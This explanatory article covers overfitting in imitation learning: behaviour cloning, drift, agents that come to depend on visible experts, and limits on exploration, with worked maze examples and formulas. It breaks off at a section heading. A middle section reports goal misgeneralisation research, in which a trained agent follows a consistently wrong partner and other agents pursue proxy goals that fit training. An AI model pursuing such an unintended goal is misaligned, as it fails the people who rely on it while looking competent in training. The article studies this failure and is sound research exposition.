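# Overfitting to demonstrations in learning from a teacher

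## Learning from a teacher, and what it means to overfit to one

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns a skill from the behaviour of another agent that already has it. The learner, or student, may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. The teacher may be a person, a hand-written program or another trained model. Engineers use these methods when a task, such as driving, is easier to show than to specify. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, add that letting a robot learn by unrestricted trial and error can be costly or unsafe.

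A student can become so closely tied to its teacher that it copies where copying is wrong, fails once the teacher is gone, or never finds a better way to do the task. These faults can all be called overfitting to the demonstrations, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### The basic quantities, in one maze

In a simple example, a maze has its start in one corner and its goal in the opposite one. Reaching the goal earns 30 points, and every step costs one. The teacher always turns left at a fork near the start and follows a safe route along the outer wall, which takes 20 steps and so earns 10 points. The right-hand branch reaches the goal in 8 steps, for 22 points, but passes a few pits that send a careless walker back to the start. Because the teacher never turns right, no recording of the teacher contains this shortcut.

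A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Usually it is a neural network that takes in the situation s (here, the agent's cell and the layout of the walls) and gives each possible action a a probability, written π(a | s). *Reward* is the number the task pays out after each action, here the points. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial: the agent makes complete attempts at the task, called rollouts, and training adjusts the network to maximise the expected total reward,

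J(π) = E( r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over rollouts of the policy π itself. One of the oldest algorithms of this kind, REINFORCE, makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less so.

The signal comes only from actions the agent has tried. An agent that never turns right at the fork gets no evidence about the 22 points, however many thousand times it walks the wall. It needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. A common method, called ε-greedy, is to act at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise take the action that currently looks best. The random moves lose points in the short run. But Price and Boutilier (2011) point out in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* that without them, a learner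 acting on an inaccurate early estimate may never make the moves that would correct it.

A *demonstration* is a recorded run of the teacher, a sequence of situations each paired with the action the teacher took. *Behaviour cloning* treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the usual loss for one pair:

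loss(s, a) = −ln π(a | s),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. Suppose the student is undecided at the fork and gives each branch a probability of 0.5. The teacher went left, so the loss is 0.69. Once training has raised the probability of left to 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and there is almost nothing more to gain. Reward appears nowhere in the formula. A right turn into the shortcut counts as an error just as a step into a wall does.

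Two further quantities describe how the student's probabilities lie. *Entropy* measures how spread out they are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s),

with the sum running over the possible actions. The undecided student has an entropy of 0.69 at the fork, and the student that goes left 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.06. Cloning a consistent teacher therefore drives entropy towards zero. If the same student later switches to RL, it starts out trying the right-hand branch about once in a hundred visits.

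*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

The KL divergence between teacher and student depends on the order in which they are compared. If the teacher turned right once in a hundred times and the student half the time, the divergence from teacher to student would be 0.64, and from student to teacher 1.61. The second figure is larger because that direction heavily penalizes the student for doing what the teacher almost never does. Engineers also add a KL penalty to RL to keep a student near a reference policy. The best attainable policy is then a reweighted version of the reference.

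### How a teacher enters training

In the simplest case, the student learns from recorded demonstrations and never interacts with the teacher. The teacher may be a scripted controller, an already trained policy, or a person steering the robot with a joystick.

With live advice, the teacher takes part while the student is learning. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the best-known method of this type, the student acts, the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken, and the student trains again on the enlarged dataset. Gammelli and colleagues also describe schemes in which the student estimates its own confidence and gets a new demonstration wherever confidence is low, or in which the teacher temporarily takes control.

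A student can also learn by watching a teacher act in the same world. Price and Boutilier put a learner in a grid world where it could see where a "mentor" went, but not the mentor's choice of action or its rewards. The learner used what it saw to revise its own estimates of which places were worth reaching. In a 25-by-25 maze with a 133-step solution, the watching learner had a reliable route after about 20,000 steps, while a learner on its own needed around 200,000. The watching learner kept its own rewards and went on exploring, so it could disregard the mentor. A teacher can also widen the range of things a student tries, as well as narrow it. In another of their mazes, which reverses the running example, the mentor used a dangerous shortcut and the learner had found only the long way round. Watching the mentor almost doubled the rate at which the learner reached its goal.

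Finally, the teacher may be a model whose outputs the student matches, which is called distillation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) separates this from imitation proper. At a crossroads, a car trained by imitation learns that the expert turned right, while one trained by distillation also gets information about the alternative, because it learns that the teacher gave "right" a probability of, say, 0.8 and "left" 0.2. In on-policy distillation, the student matches the teacher on the student's own attempts.

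Language models learn from teachers in the same ways, under other names. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, is behaviour cloning. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the sum of −ln of the probability the model gives each token in the example. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls SFT and behaviour cloning closely related, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) equates them. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) explains that SFT makes the same kind of update as RL with two changes: the attempts come from the teacher instead of the student, and every attempt has a weight of 1, whatever reward it would have earned. The same paper describes SFT as minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student, and on-policy distillation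 as minimising it in the reverse direction.

### Three different failures

One reason a student of the wall-walking teacher might do badly is *ordinary overfitting*, where the student fails in a new situation in which the teacher would have succeeded. For example, if the inner and outer walls are moved, the teacher finds its way around the new perimeter, but the student makes the turns of the old maze and walks into a wall.

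Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, measured this with 5-by-5 mazes, using separate sets of 100 for training, validation and testing. Behaviour cloning with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, solved every training maze, 56% of the validation mazes and 53% of the test mazes. The program that supplied the demonstrations can solve any of these mazes. They also found that the problem goes unnoticed on popular benchmarks because the test situations are so close to the training ones. In MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, replaying one fixed list of recorded actions from 100 different starts was enough to pass.

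A second possibility is *drift*. The student has learned to take the right action almost every time on the teacher's route, but an occasional error carries it to a cell the teacher never visited. The recordings don't show how to get back from there, so the next action is a guess that may lead further away. If the student errs on 1% of steps, about 18% of its 20-step runs will include at least one error. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the task. Language models have a similar problem. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that behaviour that looks robust when the model continues curated text can prove brittle when it continues its own.

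Drift and ordinary overfitting can occur together, but DAgger helps to tell them apart because it supplies the teacher's action in the cells the student strays into. Gavenski and Rodrigues collected these corrections only in the training mazes. With a network smaller than ResNet-18, DAgger solved 57% of the training mazes, compared with 37% for plain cloning. On the test mazes the figures were 4% and 2%, so correcting the student along its own path did little to help it in mazes it had never seen.

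The remaining possibility is that the student is *tied to the teacher's strategy*. This student walks the wall route correctly, even in new mazes, and recovers from every slip. Its imitation is sound, but it earns only 10 of the 22 available points. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitation learning usually aims to replicate the expert, not to discover better strategies. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a performance ceiling that remains even when imitation is perfect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, makes the stronger claim that a model trained to imitate can at best equal its demonstrator. That is true of an exact copy of one consistent teacher, but it is less clear when the teacher is uneven, because a student trained on only the best runs can beat the teacher's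 average.

The student can depend on the teacher in a cruder way if the teacher is visible during training. It may learn only to follow the teacher, without learning any route. Such a student earns its 10 points when the teacher is present, stands still when alone, and follows a confused teacher into a pit.

A useful test is to ask how a perfect copy of the teacher would have done. It would succeed in the rearranged maze or one cell off the route, so a student that fails there needs to copy the teacher more closely. At the fork, a perfect copy earns 10 points, and the problem is copying too closely. More demonstrations in more mazes reduce ordinary overfitting, and DAgger reduces drift, but neither makes the student less dependent on the teacher's strategy, because the new label at every fork is still "left".

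### Why imitation accuracy does not reveal the tie

The standard check on a trained model is to set some data aside and measure the loss on it. In behaviour cloning, this loss measures how well the student predicts the teacher's actions in demonstrations it has not seen. On average it equals the teacher's own entropy plus the KL divergence from teacher to student, so the best possible score goes to an exact copy of the teacher, which earns 10 points. A student that has learned the shortcut, and turns right with probability 0.99, has a loss of 4.61 at the fork against 0.01 for the copy, although it earns more than twice as much when it avoids the pits. Adding held-out demonstrations does not correct this, because they contain neither the rewards nor the cells of the shortcut.

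Robot experiments show a different weakness of the same measure, in that a policy can have low imitation error and still usually fail at the task. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several types of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real attempts. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts the arm never left its rest position, a failure that could not appear in the held-out demonstrations because the demonstrator always moved. Cutting the idle moments from the start of the training recordings raised the success of matched versions of this policy from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, but the held-out errors did not predict this improvement.

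Some of that mismatch is an artefact, since Cowling had to score different policies over different lengths of movement. But two policies scored over the same length had nearly equal held-out errors (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%. The measure still has some use, since lower error went with more success among the weaker policy's attempts in which the arm started. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found, in simulation, that held-out error ranked robot policies almost perfectly when they differed only in length of training, but in nearly the reverse order when they differed in the amount of data.

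Testing a student on real attempts will reveal an arm that never moves, but it may not reveal that the student is tied to the teacher's strategy. The wall-walking student reaches the goal every time, and its 100% success rate doesn't show that a shorter route exists. Someone has to know, or find out, that 22 points were possible. This is a good reason to study the problem in small artificial worlds, where researchers can compute the best strategy.

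### Three explanations and four open questions

One explanation for why a student overfits to its teacher is limited exploration. The student rarely tries actions the teacher did not demonstrate, so it never learns which of them would earn a higher reward.

Another problem is a mismatch between teacher and student. If the teacher acts on information or abilities that the student lacks, its actions are the wrong ones for the student to copy. *RAIL* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which two situations look different to the teacher but the same to the student, so the student must respond to both in the same way, whatever the teacher does. In the maze, the teacher might see the pits while the student cannot.

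The last explanation is that the demonstrations are too narrow to show the rule behind them, so the student learns a wrong rule that fits them equally well. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), a robotics competition entry, reports a student that learned to make a 4 cm stroke when it should have pushed as far as a switch, because the two were indistinguishable in the teacher's runs.

These explanations are compatible, and more than one may be at work in a given system, but they lead to different expectations on four questions:

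- Does more exploration loosen the tie? It should if the student merely lacks experience of the alternatives. If the student cannot see the pits, exploring may only teach it to stay away from them.
- What does regularisation do, meaning any restraint on how closely a model fits its data? It might stop a student from fixing on accidental details of the demonstrations, or, as a penalty for leaving the teacher's policy, hold it to the wall route.
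- Can a student surpass a flawed teacher without exploring at all? If the trouble lies in narrow demonstrations, better-chosen ones might be enough. If it lies in untried actions, they should not be.
- Should the student be free to depart from its teacher in the first place? The wall route costs 12 points, but the teacher may have had a reason to avoid the pits that the points leave out.

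## Experiments in which agents came to depend on an expert

Published experiments have produced agents much like the maze student that only follows a visible teacher and stands still when alone. The best-documented examples come from research on *social learning*, in which an agent trained by RL shares its environment with an expert. The agent can watch the expert, but it is rewarded only for what it does itself and gets no extra reward for copying.

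### An agent that lost the ability to work alone

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game, Goal Cycle, in which exploring alone carries a heavy penalty. The agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid but sees only a 7-by-7 patch at a time. The grid contains three identical-looking goal tiles, which the agent has to visit repeatedly in a hidden order that it must discover anew in each episode. It earns 1 point for the first tile it touches, whichever it is, and 1 for each later tile in the right order, but loses 1.5 for each wrong tile.

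Three tiles allow only two orders, so a single wrong step reveals which one is right. A skilled agent is penalized at most once per episode and then collects a point at every tile. A beginner that picks the next tile at random is right half the time and loses 0.25 points per tile on average. It would do better to touch one tile and stop, which is what every agent that Ndousse and colleagues trained alone ended up doing, with a score of 1.

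The experts were agents that had learned the game under a low penalty, which the researchers then raised in stages. They had no secret information and, like the other agents, had to find the order by trial and error in each episode. An agent's colour shifted from red towards blue as it collected points and went back to red after a penalty, so an onlooker could see which agents were doing well.

Agents trained with a standard RL algorithm still stopped after one tile, even when placed next to these experts. Such an algorithm adjusts the policy only in response to the agent's own rewards, so a beginner that receives no reward does not learn from watching an expert perform well.

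Ndousse and colleagues solved this with an *auxiliary prediction loss*, a second training target for the same network. Given its current view sₜ and its action aₜ, the network has to predict its next view:

loss = (1/T) Σ | sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁ |,

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted view and T is the number of steps. When an expert is in sight, a good prediction has to include where the expert will step next. The network therefore learns something about the expert's behaviour even in an episode without reward. The loss doesn't pay the agent for moving as the expert moves, and an agent that keeps incurring penalties behind a bad partner can still learn to avoid it.

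The researchers trained each version five times, changing only the random seed. With the prediction loss and good experts nearby, most runs ended with a higher score than the experts, although some failed to learn at all. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed it. With mediocre experts, one of the five runs scored higher than the experts.

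Following experts was also useful in new environments. Ndousse and colleagues moved the trained agents, without further training, to a game with four tiles and six possible orders, and to two larger worlds with walls and a single hidden goal. Each had new experts, and the agents followed them. Students trained by behaviour cloning did worse in all three environments than the experts they had copied.

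Ndousse and colleagues also tested an agent from one of their runs without experts, at points throughout its training in the same three-tile game. At first the agent did well alone, because it had learned to find the order by trial. After about 500,000 episodes its score alone began to fall, while its score with experts kept rising. By the end it followed experts when it could see them and otherwise did not try to explore. Ndousse and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the presence of experts, though they add that it is a safe strategy where exploring can lose so much reward.

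Experts had been present in every training episode, so an agent lost no reward when its solo skill decayed, and training did nothing to maintain that skill. The researchers therefore resumed training from the agent as it was at about 500,000 episodes, this time with 75% of episodes alone and 25% with experts. This version kept its solo skill and did better alone than agents trained only alone, which had never got past the first tile. With experts present, it scored about as well as the version that had always trained with them, in both the three-tile and four-tile games.

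This is good evidence that solo episodes can preserve a skill, but the switch came as the decline was beginning, so the result doesn't show whether they can restore a lost one. The comparison also follows only one run, and Ndousse and colleagues did not look closely at other mixtures.

An appendix reports a version of the experiment without the penalty for a wrong tile, so a random guess gains half a point on average instead of losing a quarter. Agents trained under this rule did not come to rely on the experts, although they could watch them. They learned much the same solitary strategy as the experts had, and got similar scores in the four-tile game. The appendix compares only two penalties, 0 and 1.5, so it doesn't show how large the penalty has to be before agents stop exploring.

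### Measuring reliance on the expert

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) extends the game to three dimensions. The same DeepMind team first presented the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). It crosses a simulated landscape with hills and obstacles to reach coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining 1 point for each correct sphere and losing 1 for each wrong one. Going round the cycle in either direction counts as correct, so with n spheres a random guess at the order is correct with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order from the start, unlike the experts in Goal Cycle.

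The team wanted an agent that could watch an expert in a world the agent had never seen and then continue without the expert. During such a test, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes, a component that passes a summary of what has happened so far from each step to the next.

To train this ability, the team used *expert dropout*, in which the expert bot has some probability of switching between visible and hidden at each step of an episode. Earlier researchers had removed the expert only for whole episodes. An agent that can only follow scores nothing while the bot is hidden, so dropout rewards agents for remembering the route. The team also used an auxiliary loss that trained the network to predict its partner's position.

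In one experiment, an agent trained with dropout and an agent trained without it each saw the expert for 900 steps before the expert was removed. The agent trained without dropout could not continue the task alone. The other kept scoring well for several more 900-step periods, although no training episode had been longer than 1,800 steps.

The team summed up such results in a single number, the cultural transmission score:

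CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E.

E is the expert's score, A_full is the agent's score when the expert is present throughout, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo is its score with no expert. If the expert scores 20, four simple kinds of agent give the following results.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
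| Follows the expert and remembers the route | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A CT score of 0 means that the expert made no difference, either because the agent didn't need it or because the agent couldn't use it. These cases can be distinguished only by the solo score, and both occur in practice. An agent that the DeepMind team trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres, scored zero and had a CT of 0.

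In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) found that agents in a survival game modelled on Minecraft did not come to depend on the expert. The agents' CT scores were −0.06 without an auxiliary loss and −0.01 with one. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to benefit from experts in demanding tasks. But agents that never saw the expert reached an average of 15.4 of the game's 22 achievements, against the expert's 15.8, so the expert had little to teach them.

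*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that values in the middle of the scale are also ambiguous. An agent that follows and remembers imperfectly, with scores of 16, 14 and 0, gets the same 0.75 as the perfect follower with no memory.

With the solo score beside it, the measure is informative. In a small, flat world with four spheres, the team watched CT and the agent's total score over a whole training run and saw four phases:

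1. The agent explored and learned to move about, with little improvement in score.
2. It learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the route while the bot was hidden, and CT approached 1.
4. It became independent. CT fell back towards 0 while the score continued to rise.

In the last phase the agent tried out spheres, worked out the order from the results and then kept to it, whether or not the expert bot was there. It was slightly more efficient than the bot, which always steers through the centre of a sphere although touching the edge is enough. The agent had learned this skill with the expert's help and then stopped needing the expert, while agents trained without one never got this far. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, the agent that always trained with experts was independent at first and later came to rely on them.

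The team deliberately kept the work's best-known agent from reaching the fourth phase. They wanted an agent that learns from others in complicated worlds, and an independent agent has stopped doing so. They therefore used *automatic domain randomisation*, a curriculum that adjusts the range of training worlds to the agent's progress. When CT rises above an upper threshold, the range widens to include, for example, larger worlds, rougher ground or more obstacles. The range narrows when CT falls below a lower threshold.

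In one run the curriculum controlled only the size of the world, raising the upper limit from 16 to 37 metres a side. CT stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training instead of collapsing. For the final agent, the curriculum kept CT between roughly 0.75 and 0.85. Whenever the agent came close to mastering one set of worlds, it met harder ones, where it did best by watching the bot.

The formula implies that if the agent never scores more than the expert, CT can be at most 1 − A_solo/E. CT can then reach 0.75 only if the agent, when alone, earns no more than a quarter of the expert's score. A curriculum that keeps CT at that level or higher therefore also keeps the agent in worlds it cannot manage alone. In one example from Bhoopchand and colleagues, the fully trained agent fails to solve the task when the bot is absent from the start.

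### A partner that is always wrong

The fully trained agent copied the bot closely. Because both directions around the cycle earn the same reward, Bhoopchand and colleagues could check whether the agent used the bot's demonstration. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent completed went in the bot's direction. When they had the bot demonstrate a wrong order and then leave, the agent kept repeating the wrong order by itself.

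Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) systematically tested the same agent for this weakness in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They paired it with an expert, a partner that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. Each pairing ran in 100 randomly generated worlds with five spheres, and the partner was visible throughout. The agent followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and scored far below a random policy. Doing nothing or wandering about would usually have earned 0 or 1.

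The agent had the information it needed to avoid this, because its network receives its most recent reward as an input. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert to the second sphere, detected the penalty and begun to try other orders. It could also navigate well, since it got past every obstacle on the way to the wrong spheres. In a separate test, the researchers flipped its view upside down, and it lost this ability and got stuck near one edge of the map. With the anti-expert, it could still navigate but did worse than an agent that couldn't.

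Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. A model misgeneralises its goal if, in a new situation, it can still do the intended task but behaves in a way that fits another goal that also gave good results in training. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the network doesn't have to represent the goal or want anything. For this agent, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" gave the same results in training because the partner was always right. The two goals lead to different actions only when the partner is wrong.

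Dependence on the partner did not come from a flawed reward, since the agent earned points only for reaching the right spheres and never for staying close to its partner. *Misspecification*, in which the designers reward the wrong thing, is a different fault, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both. The curriculum complicates this a little, because it favored following by keeping the agent in worlds where following earned the most points.

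An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards are correct, as another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows. In a small grid world, agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them. They could pick up shields for protection, but these were worth no points. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Another agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included quiet periods, and it switched to apples. Both agents received correct rewards, but only the second had trained in situations where earning points and collecting shields called for different behaviour.

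The same reasoning explains why dropout did not protect the DeepMind agent. Dropout hid the bot some of the time, but the bot was always right when it was visible. The best policy was therefore to follow the bot while it was visible and repeat what it had shown while it was hidden. Because a penalty never meant that the bot was wrong, the agent had no occasion to learn to stop following it when penalized. Dropout even prolonged the damage from a partner that made mistakes, because the agent kept repeating them from memory after the partner was gone, when an agent without a memory would have stopped.

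*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent could identify and remember the right route with up to 30% random noise in the bot's movements, and could still succeed by following the bot at 50%, although it had met no such noise in training. But the noisy bot was still a reliable guide to the right spheres, and tolerating its noise did not prepare the agent for a partner that moved smoothly to the wrong place.

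### Training with unreliable partners

The DeepMind team suggested training the agent with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different aims, so that it would learn whom to copy and when to explore for itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* tests the general idea behind this suggestion in a different game, CoinRun, where the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained this way learn to run to the end and largely ignore a coin placed elsewhere. When the researchers placed the coin at random within the last fifth of the level during training, the agents learned to go for the coin wherever it was.

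So a little variety can be enough, but in CoinRun the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before a system is in use.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with partners rather than coins, in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They trained agents alongside an "oracle", a partner that has access to the hidden answer, but deliberately corrupted its information so that it sometimes pursued a wrong answer as purposefully as a right one. The agent had several attempts in each episode. It could see the oracle throughout the first attempt, less often in each later one and not at all in the last.

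Cook and colleagues then tested the agents in chains. In each generation, an agent with an empty memory watched the best performer of the previous generation and tried to improve on what it saw. In the simplest task, guessing the digits of a hidden sequence, the chains did worse when the oracle in training had been too accurate. Cook and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, since an agent with a nearly perfect partner has little reason to learn to find things out for itself. When the oracle had been too random, the agents did not learn to use a partner at all. When its accuracy was between these extremes, the chains eventually outperformed the oracles they had trained with. In behaviour cloning, by contrast, better demonstrations generally produce a better student.

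The right amount of error in the training partners depended on the task. In a navigation game similar to Goal Cycle, the best partners were more accurate, though still imperfect. Cook and colleagues think this is because finding and following another agent is hard to learn in that game. Even agents trained with imperfect partners usually did slightly worse in their last one or two attempts, when they were mostly or entirely alone, so some dependence remained.

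These results support the remedy but fall short of the anti-expert test. In the main experiments the researchers selected the best agent of each generation as the model for the next, so no agent had to recognise and reject a partner that was consistently wrong. Ndousse and colleagues came a little closer by adding two randomly moving agents to the experts in a maze, and their social learners still outperformed the alternatives. But those learners also had good experts to follow, and an agent moving at random is easier to discount than one that heads straight for the wrong goal.

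Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, trained a student in a 10-by-10 grid world with advisers whose availability and accuracy they varied separately. Inaccurate advice was always the worst possible action. Across 25 combinations of availability and accuracy, with 50 runs each, learning failed badly when either was below 0.6. The student took advice whenever it received any, and used its own estimates or explored only when no adviser answered. With advisers always available, it never acted on its own judgement. The threshold therefore shows how much bad advice a student can tolerate if it always obeys, but is little evidence of whether a student could learn to be selective.

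*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent built to be selective about whom it learns from. The agent learns from evaluators, who approve or disapprove of its behaviour, rather than from demonstrators. In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, 80% of the evaluators penalised speed. A standard agent learned to stand still, while the selective agent, which assigned a trust weight to each evaluator, recovered its speed as the weight of the biased majority fell towards zero. In a grid world, the selective agent turned against the majority after detecting that the majority's preferences broke a fixed safety rule about lava. This rule gave the agent a standard that the evaluators did not control. The agent in the anti-expert test also had such a standard, its own reward, but had never had to use it to judge a partner.

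The remedy is plausible, and Cook and colleagues give it real support. But none of these studies tests it directly on the failure that prompted it, which would mean training an agent among unreliable partners and then pairing it with an anti-expert.

### What made the agents dependent

The Goal Cycle agent had learned to find the order by exploring alone, but it later gave this up and came to depend on the experts. This doesn't fit easily with the general argument that students stay tied to a teacher because they never discover what else would work. A mismatch in information is not a good explanation either, because at the start of an episode the experts knew no more about the order than the agent did.

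The agent lost the skill when exploring was heavily penalized and an expert was present in every episode to explore for it. In the experiments of Ndousse and colleagues, changing either condition was enough to avoid the dependence. When 75% of episodes were solo, the agent kept exploring despite the full penalty, and when there was no penalty, agents learned to manage alone although experts were always present. The agent's lack of exploration at the end was therefore a result of its training, not the original cause of its dependence on the experts. The evidence for the solo episodes comes from one run, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with more.

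By contrast, a version of the DeepMind agent in the small, flat world did go on to explore successfully after a period of following the bot. The final agent was still relying on the bot when its curriculum moved it to harder worlds, and it had never encountered a partner that was wrong. An agent from the fourth phase, which tests the order for itself, might have stopped following the anti-expert after the first penalty, but Shah and colleagues tested only the final agent, which the curriculum had kept from reaching that phase.

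## The view that limited exploration ties the student to the teacher

On this view, a student stays with its teacher's strategy because it rarely tries another. In Goal Cycle, agents stopped exploring because they lost points on wrong tiles, but a student that has cloned a consistent teacher may stop exploring even where mistakes carry no penalty.

### A mentor that directs the search

Price and Boutilier described the risk in their account of *implicit imitation*, the method behind their grid-world learner that watched a mentor. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from each place s onwards. An ordinary learner bases this estimate on the best of its own actions. Implicit imitation adds another option, which is to move as the mentor moved:

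V(s) = R(s) + γ · max( maxₐ Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t) , Σₜ P_m(t | s) V(t) ).

R(s) is the reward at s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P(t | s, a) is the learner's estimate of how likely action a is to move it from s to t, and P_m(t | s) is its estimate of how likely the mentor is to move from s to t.

In the maze with the wall route and the shortcut, a new learner doesn't know where its actions lead, so no direction looks promising. Once it has watched the mentor, the value of the goal spreads back along the wall route, cell by cell, while the shortcut's cells keep their vague initial estimates. A learner that usually heads for the highest value will therefore follow the wall.

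The formula doesn't force the learner to stay with the mentor's behaviour, since the maximum selects the learner's own actions as soon as they look better. Price and Boutilier note that if the rate of random moves falls slowly enough, the learner will in theory end up with the same optimal policy as one without a mentor. In practice, engineers cut exploration sooner to benefit from the mentor early. The learner may then settle on a working but inferior strategy because it has no evidence about the alternatives.

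Price and Boutilier tested this with mazes containing loops, where the mentor had learned to take the upper side of each loop but the learner needed to take the lower. They ran each maze ten times at each exploration setting. In the maze with the longest loops, three of the ten runs found the best route at one setting and all ten did at another. They conclude that longer stretches of disagreement with the mentor call for more exploration. Their table is confusing because it labels the settings as initial exploration rates but shows more success at lower rates. The numbers would fit the conclusion if the settings were actually the speeds at which exploration decays.

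They also defend the method by arguing that if a task is hard enough to need a mentor, there is no reason to expect that the student would have found anything better alone, and a workable strategy is better than none. This is a fair reply when the student would have failed without help, but it is weaker when the student had some chance of finding the better strategy and imitation took that chance away.

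### Why an untried strategy stays untried

Cloning a consistent teacher leaves the student with little probability of doing anything else. If RL follows, it adjusts the policy in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ ln π(actions taken),

averaged over the student's own rollouts. R is the reward of a rollout, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ ln π is the change in the network that would make those actions more probable. If all the rollouts follow the wall and earn 10 points, each one equals the baseline and the policy doesn't change. If some stumble and earn less, the student learns to walk the wall more reliably, and its next batch of rollouts is even more uniform.

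With a single fork, a student that turns right once in a hundred visits will still find the shortcut soon. But exploration becomes much harder if the better route requires five right turns in a row and any left turn leads back to the wall. A student that chooses left or right with equal probability at each fork takes the route with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and has a 96% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts. A cloned student that turns right with probability 0.01 takes it with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and has about a one in ten thousand chance of finding it in a million attempts.

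This calculation assumes that the student gets no extra reward until it has made all five turns. If each right turn earned a point, RL could reinforce the first one, then the second, and the student would never need to make all five by luck. The calculation also assumes that each departure is as unlikely as the last. A language model might rarely begin a proof by an unusual method, but once it has written the first line, it may be likely to write the rest. The extreme figure therefore applies to strategies that bring extra reward only at the end and stay improbable at every step.

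Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E3-TIR*, use the same arithmetic to argue for expert guidance. They consider a task with eight steps, each of which a model gets right with probability 0.4, so it completes the task about once in 1,500 attempts. If the model starts from the point an expert reached after six steps, only two remain, and eight attempts give it a 75% chance of at least one success. A demonstration therefore makes strategies near the teacher's much easier to find. Whether this helps or harms depends on how close the best strategy is to the teacher's.

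Theoretical work suggests that a cleverer algorithm can't entirely avoid the problem. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well a starting model covers the best policy by the *coverage coefficient*,

C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where π_ref is the starting model, π* is the best policy under a given KL penalty, and the maximum is over all prompts x and responses y. Roughly, C is the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. If the best policy nearly always took the five-turn route, C would be about 32 for the undecided student and ten billion for the cloned one.

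For a simple class of policies, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of C samples, up to a limit set by the KL penalty. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of responses that need grading, but it can't remove the computation needed to generate responses. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related result for methods that search directly among policies. Even when some set of starting situations would make exploration easy, a learner that isn't given this set cannot, in general, make up for its absence efficiently.

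### Language models that imitate for too long

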